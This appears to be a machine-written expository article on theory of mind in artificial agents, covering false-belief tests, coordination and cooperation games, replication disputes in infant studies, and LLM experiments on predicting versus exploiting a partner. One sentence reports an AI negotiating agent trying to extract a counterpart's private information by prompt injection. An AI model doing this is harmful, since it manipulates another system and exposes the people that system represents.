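# Artificial agents that model each other's beliefs and intentions: effects of spontaneous social reasoning on coordination, cooperation and predictability

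## What it means for one agent to model another, and when it matters

An artificial agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and adjusts its later choices to the results. When two agents share a task or a market, the value of an action to one often depends on what the other does. Each therefore has a reason to predict its partner (here, the other agent in an interaction, whether or not the two have the same interests). One way to do this is to work out what the partner knows, wants and intends to do.

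Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Social reasoning is the use of this ability when deciding what to do or say. The modern study of theory of mind goes back to 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) explain in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* that it is called a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, so predicting behaviour from them requires a model that makes assumptions about how minds work.

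### Belief, desire and intention

A boy called Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. Children who hear this story are asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. The correct answer, the blue cupboard, rests on attributing to Maxi a desire for chocolate, a belief that it is in the blue cupboard, and therefore an intention to open that one. The story is a useful test because Maxi's belief is false, so a child who simply reports where the chocolate is will say "green". *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results from 1983: none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, against 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

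Any of the three states can change while another stays fixed. If Maxi has lost his appetite, he still believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard but doesn't open either cupboard. If he saw the move through a window, he still wants the chocolate but opens the green cupboard.

The same analysis applies to software. In Overcooked, a cooperative video game that researchers use as a test, two agents cook and deliver onion soup. Suppose a wall hides the pot from one agent, and its partner has just added the last onion. The agent behind the wall still has the goal of delivering soup, but it doesn't know the pot is full, so it goes to get another onion. A partner that considers only the shared goal will expect that agent to fetch a plate, and the soup will sit in the pot, whereas a partner that also considers what the agent could see will fetch the plate itself. For an artificial agent, then,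 "belief" can mean the information it holds, right or wrong, "desire" its goal or reward, and "intention" the action or plan it has chosen.

*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) notes that research on automated planning separates intending an action from intending a state. The difference matters for prediction because an agent that intends to fetch an onion goes to the pile even after learning that the pot is full, while an agent that intends the pot to be full turns back.

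### Obstacle, habit or mind

In the experiments in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the simplest agent treats its partner as part of the environment. Its decision depends only on the present state, so it responds to the partner's position as it would to a wall's. It can steer around a partner that is already in its path, but it cannot anticipate what the partner will choose next.

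An agent can model its partner as a pattern of behaviour. In one of Mu and colleagues' set-ups, each agent receives a running count of how often its partner has picked each option. The agent can use this record to predict the partner's next move, as long as the partner keeps behaving as before.

The third approach, modelling the partner as a holder of beliefs and goals, also predicts what the partner will do in situations that the record of past behaviour does not cover. If Maxi has gone to the blue cupboard twenty times, a count of those visits predicts that he will go there again, whether or not he saw the chocolate being moved. This prediction is right in the story, where he did not see the move, but would be wrong if he had. Only a model that tracks what he saw gives different predictions in the two cases.

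Critics tested early claims that language models have theory of mind in the same way. Models of the GPT-3.5 period passed stories like Maxi's, but van Duijn and colleagues report that small changes that reversed the logic, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors, sharply reduced the models' scores. Today's leading models match people across a range of such tests. However, a correct answer to a familiar story remains weak evidence, because a model can give the same answer by repeating a memorised pattern as by inferring what someone believes.

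A system that learns only from behaviour is not limited to habits. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes neural networks that model other agents solely from their observed behaviour and can infer false beliefs when those agents see only part of their surroundings. The sensible test is therefore whether a system's predictions change correctly when its partner's information changes, regardless of the system's internal structure. Gurney and colleagues raise a different objection, that the designers of one such network let it see the whole environment and asked it only to predict the observed agent's next action, so the design determined what the network attended to. The network and the story tests both show what a system can do when given the problem, but not that it would model a partner without being asked.

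### Coordination and cooperation

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when it is useful to predict another agent's choice. Mu and colleagues use a game in which two agents choose between options A and B at the same time, without communicating. Each agent earns 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's score and the second is its partner's.

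| | Partner takes A | Partner takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes A | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Agent takes B | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best response is the action that earns it the most points, given what its partner does. Here the best response to A is B, and the best response to B is A. If the agent thinks its partner will take A with probability *p*, then taking A earns it 5(1 − *p*) points on average and taking B earns it 5*p*, so it should take B whenever *p* is above one half. If the partner's choice does not depend on the agent's own reasoning, an agent that predicts that choice correctly with probability *q* and best-responds to its prediction earns an average of 5*q* points a round, compared with 2.5 for choosing by coin toss.

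A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which neither agent gains by changing its own action alone. This game has two equilibria in definite actions, A with B and B with A. (In a third, both agents toss a fair coin and average 2.5.) Both agents want to reach one of the first two, but the payoffs give them no reason to prefer either. This is a coordination problem, a situation in which agents want compatible actions but more than one compatible combination exists. Similarly, two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely only if they swerve to different sides. If each driver predicts the other and both change sides at once, they still collide, so each has a reason to think about the other's thinking.

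The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. Each agent can cooperate or defect, and with conventional numbers the payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. Defection is the best response in both cases, so it is a dominant action, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet both agents would be better off if they both cooperated, since each would get 3 instead of 1. This is a cooperation problem, in which each agent can gain privately by an act that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it.

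An agent may be good at cooperation and bad at coordination, or the reverse. Van Duijn and colleagues review experiments in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game whose players prefer different meeting points, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every round, whereas people usually end up taking turns. These models are generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but they are still a reason to measure coordination and cooperation separately.

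### When an agent can do without a model of its partner's mind

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares only about its own points gains nothing from predicting the other player's move, because it should defect either way. When the game is repeated, a prediction can help. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4, after one defection by the other player, defected for the rest of the game. With *n* rounds left against such a partner, defecting now earns 5 points and then 1 in every later round, or *n* + 4 in all, while mutual cooperation to the end earns 3*n*. Cooperation therefore earns more if at least three rounds remain. Against a partner that always cooperated, constant defection would earn 5*n*. The better choice depends on the partner's strategy, which is not in the payoff table.

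Communication removes most of the difficulty from a pure coordination problem. One agent announces that it will take A, and the other takes B, because the first has no motive to lie. They can still clash if both speak at once, so they need an order of speaking. An announcement helps much less in the prisoner's dilemma, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs. A partner with opposed interests can also exploit open conversation. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying Financial Times reporting, describes how Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, an agent tried to extract private information by prompt injection, which means planting text that the other model may obey as an instruction.

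A fixed rule can replace both prediction and communication. Drivers who all keep to the right do not need to infer each other's intentions, provided that the rule is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on). Software agents can also follow shared rules. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find one another, delegate tasks and return results over the web, though only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Such a protocol specifies how agents exchange a task or an offer, but does not ensure that the offer is good or honest.

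Shared rules also reduce how much agents need to model each other. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to model the other agent, and then reasoning correctly at that depth. In their review of research on people and other animals, cooperative tasks often need very little modelling because the participants can rely on social norms. Deeper modelling takes time and energy, and in a cooperative setting it can lead an agent to suspect harm where none is meant. An agent that does too little modelling can miss real malice. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, faces this choice in practice. According to 凤凰网, it wants agents that negotiate for people to be sceptical of their counterparts without becoming overly suspicious.

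Modelling the partner is worth doing mainly when rules and messages are not enough. This happens when information is hidden, as in the kitchen with the wall, where the partner acts on what it has seen and the same goal can lead to different actions. It also happens when several joint plans are equally good. Mu and colleagues include a cramped grid in which two agents must pass each other to reach their targets. Either agent could step away from its own target to make room, so each needs some idea of whether the other will. This is harder with a new partner, because agents with a shared history may have settled on a convention about who gives way, while strangers have none. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for working with an unseen partner without joint training or communication beforehand.

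### How artificial agents come to interact

Some agents acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. Over many repetitions, it learns a policy, a rule that links states to actions. When several agents learn together, each one's reward also depends on the others' policies, which change as they learn. Reinforcement learning does not require any agent to represent another's beliefs. If an agent has such a representation, either it developed because it helped to earn reward or a designer built it in.

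A language-model agent is a large language model set up to choose actions over several steps. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that writes the model's prompts, calls tools, stores information and repeats the steps of reasoning, acting and observing. Two such agents can interact simply by having each one's message added to the other's next prompt. Designers can also use the harness to require social reasoning. In Mu and colleagues' agents, one module prompts the model to predict its partner's action, and another gives the model that prediction when it chooses its own action. Their results therefore apply to prompted reasoning and are only indirect evidence of what a model does unprompted.

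Agents of this kind already bargain on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed participants about what they wanted to trade, and each participant's agent then posted listings, exchanged offers and closed deals. In a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six Anthropic offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. Each participant had also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. When Anthropic re-ran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions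 did.

凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their owners' lists so that every participant would get one. Agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better for their owners. Such a concession looks like attention to what other people wanted, but a general tendency to be accommodating could produce the same trade.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to transact and coordinate at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. Nobody in such a market will be there to tell each agent when to consider its partner's point of view, so much depends on spontaneous social reasoning, which starts without a question, instruction or cue. It matters whether this reasoning helps agents coordinate and cooperate, and whether it makes them more or less predictable to one another and to the people who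 rely on them.

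## What makes social reasoning spontaneous

Gurney and colleagues distinguish prompted from spontaneous theory of mind. Prompted reasoning about another mind follows an outside cue, usually a question, while spontaneous reasoning comes from mental processes that a person does not intend and perhaps cannot control. In their example, a shopper in a queue sees what the next customer is buying and supposes, without trying to and without any particular prompt, that the customer is celebrating a success at work. A friend then whispers that the purchases are wasteful, which may prompt the shopper to think the customer is careless with money.

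An AI shopping assistant that interprets a customer's purchase for itself might keep quiet, while one that its developer has primed to watch for overspending might bring up the budget. Either response can be a mistake, since silence may let the customer overdraw an account and a warning may spoil a celebration. Prompts can also be accidental. A child who overhears two adults discussing the harm done by somebody's bad behaviour may start thinking about the victim, just as if a parent had asked the child to.

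Researchers draw this distinction mainly because the way they ask a question affects the answer they get. In the Sally-Anne test, a version of the Maxi story acted out with dolls, the researcher asks the child where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. A child who watched the skit without being asked anything might never have thought about what Sally believes. The question can also hide an ability. Children with better impulse control do better on such tests, so some wrong answers may come from children who understand Sally's mistake but cannot resist naming the marble's real location. An adult might even give the "wrong" answer for a good reason, such as thinking that Sally knows Anne and expects the theft.

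Tests of language models have the same weakness. Wagner and colleagues took questions from two demanding false-belief benchmarks and asked models only how many levels of nested belief each question required. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this. The questions made the need for theory of mind obvious, so the benchmarks mostly measured whether a model could reason correctly once it knew that. The need would be at least as obvious to newer models. Such a benchmark cannot detect a model that ignores a partner's beliefs whenever nobody mentions them, or one that speculates about beliefs when it has no reason to.

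Gurney and colleagues conclude that a "robust" artificial social intelligence, meaning one that reasons socially as well as an adult human, needs to be able both to answer questions about what people think and to notice, without being asked, that somebody is searching for something and offer to help. This conclusion nearly follows from their definition, because adults do both. It does not show that an agent with both abilities coordinates better than one that waits for a question, and Gurney and colleagues take no position on which approach is best. They suggest that building prompts into an agent's architecture may stop its social reasoning from generalising to new situations, but they did not test this hypothesis.

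### Four properties under one word

Gurney and colleagues' definition stresses lack of intention and control, but they require a robust system only to reason about minds without explicit or deliberate prompts. "Spontaneous" can cover at least four different properties. The reasoning may occur without an external cue in the agent's present situation. It may be outside the agent's control, so that it runs even when the agent would do better without it. It may influence what the agent does, and the agent may be able to report it.

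A poker player can wonder what an opponent is planning without being cued to, but can also stop at will. The shopper's theory about the customer may not affect what the shopper does. What people do can also differ from what they report. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes a 1994 experiment in which Clements and Perner told children aged three to four and a half a story like Maxi's. The children looked towards the place where the character wrongly believed the object to be, but more than half of them failed to indicate that place when asked.

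Here, social reasoning counts as spontaneous if no cue prompts it, because this property matters most for agents that trade or cooperate without supervision. The other three properties must still be established in each case. Writers on AI also call an ability spontaneous when it appears in training without anyone designing it. Michal Kosinski used the word this way in 2023 when he argued that theory of mind may have "spontaneously emerged" in language models. His tests asked the models direct questions, so their use of the ability was prompted.

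### Infants who cannot be asked

To test whether people track beliefs without being asked, psychologists turned to where people look. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon showed 15-month-old infants an actor who hid a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, and the actor either saw this happen or did not. The actor then reached into one of the boxes. When the actor had missed the move, infants looked longer if the actor reached into the box that held the toy than if the actor reached into the original one. Longer looking is a conventional sign of surprise, so Onishi and Baillargeon inferred that the infants had expected the actor to act on a false belief. If so, the infants were tracking a belief without being asked about it, years before most children can answer such a question.

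As Zimmer notes, sceptics proposed a simpler explanation, that infants learn a rule about behaviour, such as that people search for things where they last saw them, and apply it without representing any belief. The result has also proved hard to reproduce. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on it with 18-month-olds, but the infants' looking times suggested no clear prediction about an actor with a false belief. They suggest that infants of this age might track who knows something and who does not, without consistently representing what a mistaken person believes. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025), which measured pupil size, found no sign that 18-month-olds predicted an agent's action correctly, whether the agent's belief was true or false.

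Another method records where people look before an actor moves. Senju and colleagues used it in 2009 with autistic adults who could answer explicit questions about false beliefs. Unlike non-autistic adults, they did not look ahead to the place where a mistaken actor would search. The study's title describes this as "an absence of spontaneous theory of mind in Asperger syndrome". Gurney and colleagues cite the study for almost the opposite point, that psychologists underestimated autistic people until they began to test for spontaneous theory of mind. The study's actual finding would support their case better, because it would show that people who can reason about false beliefs when asked may not reason the same way unprompted.

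That conclusion depends on the looking task, which has replicated poorly. Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, repeated four influential versions with the original stimuli and procedures. Only one reliably reproduced the original result, and it stopped doing so once they removed confounds. Scores on the different versions also did not correlate, although they should if all four measured the same ability. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds, with two of the original researchers on the team. Only about half of the children looked to where the actor was about to act. The task therefore did not reliably get children to predict the action at all, so the result is little evidence about whether their predictions depend on the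 actor's beliefs.

The largest test so far began by fixing that problem. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025; full manuscript reprinted by team member Zimmer) brought together researchers who had reported the original effects and researchers who had failed to replicate them. In 47 laboratories, 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In the first few films, the mouse hid in one of the boxes, and both age groups looked ahead to the exit where the bear would appear. In the test films, the mouse moved from one box to the other. The bear either watched this or was away throughout, and then entered the tunnel. The picture froze for four seconds while the researchers recorded which exit participants watched.

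Of the time they spent looking at the two exits, adults spent about 58% on the one near the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it did not. (These percentages are estimates from the team's statistical model.) Adults apparently expected an ignorant bear to choose the wrong exit. Toddlers did the reverse, spending about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it did not. The team could not explain this. Toddlers may have lost track of a complicated plot, since they shifted their gaze between the two animals less often than adults did. Or they may have expected the mouse to help the ignorant bear by giving away its hiding place. No test has yet distinguished between these explanations.

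This is good evidence that adults keep track of who has seen what even when nobody asks them to. But the experiment did not test false beliefs, and a rule linking what an agent has seen to where it goes could produce the adults' result. The experiment also did not test whether the adults could control this tracking, because they had nothing else to do and may have chosen to follow the bear's point of view.

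### Avatars and arrows

Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2010), in *Seeing it their way*, tested whether people can ignore another person's view when their task does not require it. Adults saw a picture of a room with red discs on the walls and a human figure, or avatar, facing one wall. On some trials the avatar could see every disc, and on others some discs were behind its back. Before each picture, a word told participants whether to take their own point of view ("you") or the avatar's ("he" or "she"), and a digit gave a number of discs to confirm or reject. Participants did not need the avatar's view to judge their own, yet they took 48 milliseconds longer to confirm the right number when some discs were behind the avatar than when it could see them all.

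In a second experiment with another 16 people, Samson and colleagues put the "you" trials in separate blocks, so participants knew they could ignore the avatar for a long stretch. The delay was still 37 milliseconds. It persisted in a third experiment in which people judged only their own view. Samson and colleagues concluded that adults compute what others see quickly and involuntarily.

*Avatars and Arrows* (Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues, 2014) replaced the avatar with an arrow of the same height, area and colours. An arrow sees nothing, so the delay should have disappeared if it came from computing another person's view. In the first half of the session, when each participant had seen only one kind of figure, the delay was 77 milliseconds with the avatar and 79 with the arrow. A simple explanation is that both figures point to one side, which draws attention to the discs there, and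 the number of those discs conflicts with the total.

Cecilia Heyes, a co-author of the arrow study, calls such processes "submentalizing". They are general mechanisms of attention and memory that can produce the same behaviour as reasoning about minds, without representing any mental state. Heyes (2014) argues that they could serve people in everyday life as "both a substrate and a substitute for mentalizing". The idea matters as much for machines as for people, because an agent that relies on a substitute will appear to understand its partner until mentalizing would lead to a different action.

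Later experiments have not settled the dispute. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* reviews one in which people made errors of this kind with a human figure, an arrow and a two-coloured block, but the effect was largest with the human figure. *Patterns of multiple brain network activation in dot perspective task* reports brain scans of 82 adults in which avatars engaged parts of the network associated with thinking about minds and arrows did not. The scans suggest that similar delays can have different causes, although activity in a region does not show that the region caused the delay. According to *Age of avatar modulates the altercentric bias in a visual perspective-taking task*, results are inconsistent across experiments that used arrows or blocked the avatar's view with goggles or a barrier.

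The word "you" at the start of a trial also matters. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* (2024) describes an experiment in which Gardner and colleagues removed it, so that participants did not know the task had anything to do with points of view. The delay was no longer statistically significant. This is hard to explain if the whole effect comes from pointing, since the avatar still faced one side of the room. It also counts against the claim that people compute what others see without any cue. Perhaps people take in the avatar's view involuntarily, but only once something has made points of view relevant.

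### Three artificial cases

A kitchen agent much like those Mu and colleagues built might run code that calls a belief-predicting module before every move. Nobody has to ask the agent anything during the game, and it cannot skip the call, but its designer decided in advance when it would reason about others. Whether that reasoning is prompted depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the language model alone, the reasoning is prompted, because the surrounding code sends the model an explicit question at each step. If the agent also includes that code, the question is an internal event.

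Under either description, the module runs even when the partner's beliefs make no difference. The agent never takes Wagner and colleagues' first step, deciding whether to model the partner at all. The other properties depend on how the program is written. For example, the agent may ignore the module's output when choosing a move, and a log file may record every predicted belief, including those the agent didn't use.

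The second case is a model that learned in training to infer what its partner has seen, because doing so earned reward. When the model later meets a new partner, that reward is in the past, and the model makes the inference unprompted. The inference probably influences the model's actions, since reward depended on them. But training did not require the model to be able to describe the inference, and only a test could show whether the model can suppress it. This is spontaneous social reasoning as defined here, even though its origin is known.

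In the third case, a language model's instructions mention that "another player" will also choose between A and B. This is a weak cue because the model learns that somebody else is involved, but not what that person knows or expects. If the model infers, without being asked, that the other player has not seen the latest change to the payoffs, it goes well beyond the cue. If the instructions include that fact, the model has less to infer, and if they include a question about what the other player believes, the reasoning is plainly prompted. Spontaneity is therefore a matter of degree, and it belongs to a particular inference in a particular situation.

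### The objection from design

A critic can argue that no artificial agent reasons spontaneously, because engineers choose its architecture, training data and task, and those choices prompt whatever it does. Gurney and colleagues write that the prompts for such systems are in many ways "present in their design, training, and tasks". One of their examples is PsychSim, a simulation program whose agents plan by looking a set number of steps ahead, taking the actions of others into account. Setting that number shapes how an agent reasons about the others, much as telling people how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they will play changes how they think about each other.

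But this argument applies equally to people. Evolution and upbringing gave them their interest in other minds, and the adults in the bear-and-mouse study were watching a film that psychologists had made for the purpose. By this standard, human social reasoning is never spontaneous either, so the word "spontaneous" no longer distinguishes anything. It is more useful to separate the cause of a disposition from what triggers it on a given occasion. Training can explain why an agent tends to consider its partner's beliefs without being a cue to consider them now, just as people who learned at school to check for traffic can do so later without being told.

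*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes spontaneous theory of mind as behaviour that needs no explicit prompt and follows from more general principles, such as a bias towards paying attention to information about agents. Such a bias could be built in or trained and still count as spontaneous, because it would operate without a request. The same paper repeats a proposal to train models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" and compare how they behave. That experiment treats training as a cause to investigate, which would make little sense if training were simply a very long prompt.

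The objection holds for some systems. The observer network that Gurney and colleagues criticised had no task except predicting another agent, so nobody can tell whether it would consider other agents unprompted. The distinction applies only to agents that could do their task, well or badly, without modelling their partner. Many language-model agents meet this condition, since the same model can respond to one situation in many ways. Calling their social reasoning spontaneous should not imply that it arises without any reason.

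### What would show it in an artificial agent

An experimenter has to change what the partner knows, keep everything else as similar as possible, and never mention minds. In the soup kitchen, for example, suppose the plates are nearer to the partner, who normally fetches one when the pot is full. The partner either sees the pot through a window or faces a solid wall, and on some trials a bell rings throughout the kitchen when the pot fills. The experimenter tells the agent only to deliver as much soup as possible.

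| | No bell | Bell rings when the pot fills |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Partner knows | Partner knows |
| Wall | Partner does not know | Partner knows |

An agent that keeps track of what its partner knows will fetch the plate itself only when there is a wall and no bell. An agent that has learned to fetch plates in kitchens with walls will do so whether or not there is a bell, and one that reacts to silence will do so whether or not there is a wall. An agent that has memorised a rule about walls and bells together would still pass, so the experimenter should then test it with unfamiliar sources of information, such as a mirror or a shouted warning.

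The experimenter can then add a sentence telling the agent to consider what its partner has seen. Let *b* be how often the agent fetches the plate when the partner knows the pot is full, *u* how often it does so when the partner does not know, and *h* how often it does so when the partner does not know and the sentence is added. The fraction (*u* − *b*)/(*h* − *b*) then gives the share of the prompted effect that appears without the added sentence. With *b* at 10%, *u* at 40% and *h* at 70%, the share is one half. If *h* is no higher than *b*, the fraction is meaningless, because the agent does not use the partner's knowledge even when told to.

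The human experiments suggest some further checks. Before drawing any conclusion from a failure, the experimenter should confirm that the agent can predict its partner when nothing is hidden, a step many of the infant studies lacked. To guard against submentalizing, the experimenter can keep the scene the same and change only its description. *Beyond avatars and arrows* did this by telling some participants that an unfamiliar figure in the disc task was an alien and others that it was a mineral formation. With a language model, the experimenter could attribute the same sequence of moves to "another player" or "a random number generator". A separate test of control should make the partner's view irrelevant and instruct the agent to ignore it. If the agent's answers still shift with what the partner can see, it is failing to suppress its computation of the partner's view.

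The same approach would help interpret the concessions some agents made in the Anthropic book market. If those agents were responding to what other people wanted, changing only those wants should change their concessions.

Questions about beliefs should come after the agent has acted, because asking earlier would prompt the reasoning being tested. Schuwerk and colleagues waited until after the films to ask adult participants whether they had consciously tracked what the bear knew. If a model's written reasoning mentions the partner without being asked to, that is useful evidence of spontaneous social reasoning. The absence of such remarks proves little, since a model may use information that it never writes down.

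Researchers can also look inside the model. They might train a probe, a small classifier, to recover from the kitchen agent's internal activity whether its partner believes the pot is full. This alone would have the same limitation as the brain scans, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. So the researchers would then change the encoded belief from "not full" to "full" while leaving the kitchen unchanged. If the agent stopped going for the plate, the representation had been guiding its action.

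## Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Agents coordinate through what they do and say, so social reasoning, spontaneous or prompted, can help them only if it affects their words or actions. An agent in the soup kitchen can correctly infer that its partner has not seen the pot fill, and still fetch another onion and leave the soup in the pot.

Researchers usually take for granted that people act on their predictions about a partner. Someone who expects a friend to wait at the north entrance, for example, goes there. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this assumption fails for language models, and that most tests of the models' theory of mind therefore measure the wrong thing. A model can predict its partner accurately when asked and then choose as if it had made no prediction.

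### Two ways to score an agent

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict a partner "literal theory of mind". Suppose the partner takes actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ over *n* rounds, and the agent predicts *â*₁ to *â*ₙ. The literal loss is

*D*(*φ*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), *φ*(*â*₁, …, *â*ₙ))

Here *φ* converts actions into whatever the tester wants to compare, such as the goals or beliefs behind them, and *D* measures the distance between the two results. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, *φ* leaves the actions unchanged and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions.

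"Functional theory of mind" is the ability to adapt one's own actions to a particular partner. Let *r*ₜ be the agent's reward in round *t*, and *b*ₜ the reward that the best possible policy against the same partner would earn in that round. The functional regret is

(*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*b*₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*b*ₙ − *r*ₙ)

An agent has zero regret if no other policy would have earned it more with this partner over the whole game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that copies the agent's previous move, defecting earns more in any single round, but the best policy is to cooperate until the last round.

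The second formula does not include predictions or beliefs, because Riemer and colleagues want to define the ability by the problem it solves and leave the method open. To connect the two scores, they calculate how much regret the agent would have had if it had always best-responded to its own predictions. If this hypothetical regret is low and the actual regret is high, the agent is failing to use what it can predict.

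Regret is informative only if the best action depends on the partner. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, paper is the best response to a partner that always plays rock. Paper ties against a partner that always plays paper, which is 1 point short of the best result, and loses to one that always plays scissors, which is 2 points short. An agent that treats all three partners alike therefore falls short by an average of (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 point per round. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against every partner would have no regret, because defecting is always the best response.

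### A hundred rounds of rock

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. They asked the models to predict that move in a separate prompt, and the basic prompt for choosing an action did not mention predictions. The models could find the pattern only in the record of play and were not told to exploit it, so the experiment directly tests whether they do so unasked.

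LLaMA-2 70B Chat correctly predicted 92.1% of its partner's moves. A player who acts on a wrong prediction loses 1 or 2 points, or 1.5 on average, so the model would have lost about 0.119 points per round (0.079 × 1.5) if it had always best-responded to its own predictions. It actually lost 0.857. Over the whole game it scored about 14 points, compared with 88 for best-responding to its predictions and an average of 0 for choosing at random.

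| Player | Moves predicted | Loss per round if it followed its predictions | Actual loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

The program in the top row, which is not a language model, keeps a table of which moves have worked well and counts its partner's past moves.

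LLaMA-2 and Mixtral date from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but how they failed is still instructive. The models in these early trials chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. No opponent can exploit this policy, and Riemer and colleagues accept that it suits a contest between ideal players. But after fifty rocks in a row, an agent has good evidence that its partner is not an ideal player. The policy is even harder to defend in a coordination problem, where there is no opponent to guard against.

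The prediction scores may also overstate the models' ability to predict a partner, because a language model is trained to continue text and is likely to follow a long list of rocks with another rock. When Riemer and colleagues posed the prediction as a question, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, and when they had it reason step by step first, accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is what guessing would achieve. Some of the gap in the table therefore reflects the difference between completing a pattern and making a decision, and is weak evidence about beliefs. But that difference cannot explain all of the gap. In another trial, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, the move its partner was about to make, and it still lost 0.238 points per round, about three times as much as the program that had to learn everything from play. Because the model had been given the prediction,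 the remaining failure was in choosing the response.

DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, has the reverse gap. It lost only 0.074 points per round, but would have lost 0.544 if it had followed its own predictions. A simple habit could explain this. Against a partner that always plays the same move, a player that repeats any winning move and otherwise switches will find the winning move after at most one tie and one defeat, losing at most 3 points in 100 rounds without predicting anything. Riemer and colleagues did not establish that the model worked this way. The model did badly with some partners that react to the previous move. It lost 0.906 points per round in rock-paper-scissors and 4.789 in a prisoner's dilemma with larger payoffs, even though it correctly predicted 88.9% of its partner's moves in the prisoner's dilemma.

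Low regret with one partner is therefore weak evidence of social reasoning. It shows that the agent has adapted, which is what matters for coordinating with that partner, but an agent that adapts by habit may fail when the partner changes.

### Messages sent too late

Rock-paper-scissors has no hidden information, so it cannot test whether an agent uses its knowledge of what its partner doesn't know. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 tasks that test this. Groups of agents, usually three, work in a simulated household to move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows facts that the others do not, and can send only a few messages. The instructions give each agent its private facts but don't specify whom to tell or when.

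The functional score measures whether the objects end up as the task requires. The literal score measures how well agents answer questions about what other agents know, such as what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in. Juneja and colleagues ask these questions only after the run is over, so they cannot prompt the agents to think about their teammates' knowledge during the task. The agents do know that they have teammates to write to, which is a weak cue. Among tests of language-model agents, this is one of the closer approaches to measuring spontaneous social reasoning in action.

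Seven models attempted each task three times. On the harder of two sets of tasks, no model solved any task in all three runs, though the models answered belief questions correctly 45.0% of the time on average. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

This comparison uses a strict measure for acting (three successes out of three) and a lenient one for reporting (the average over single runs). Averaging the seven models' published scores on the same basis gives a fairer comparison.

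| | Standard set: tasks | Standard set: belief questions | Hard set: tasks | Hard set: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| Success in all three runs | 5.7% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 16.4% |

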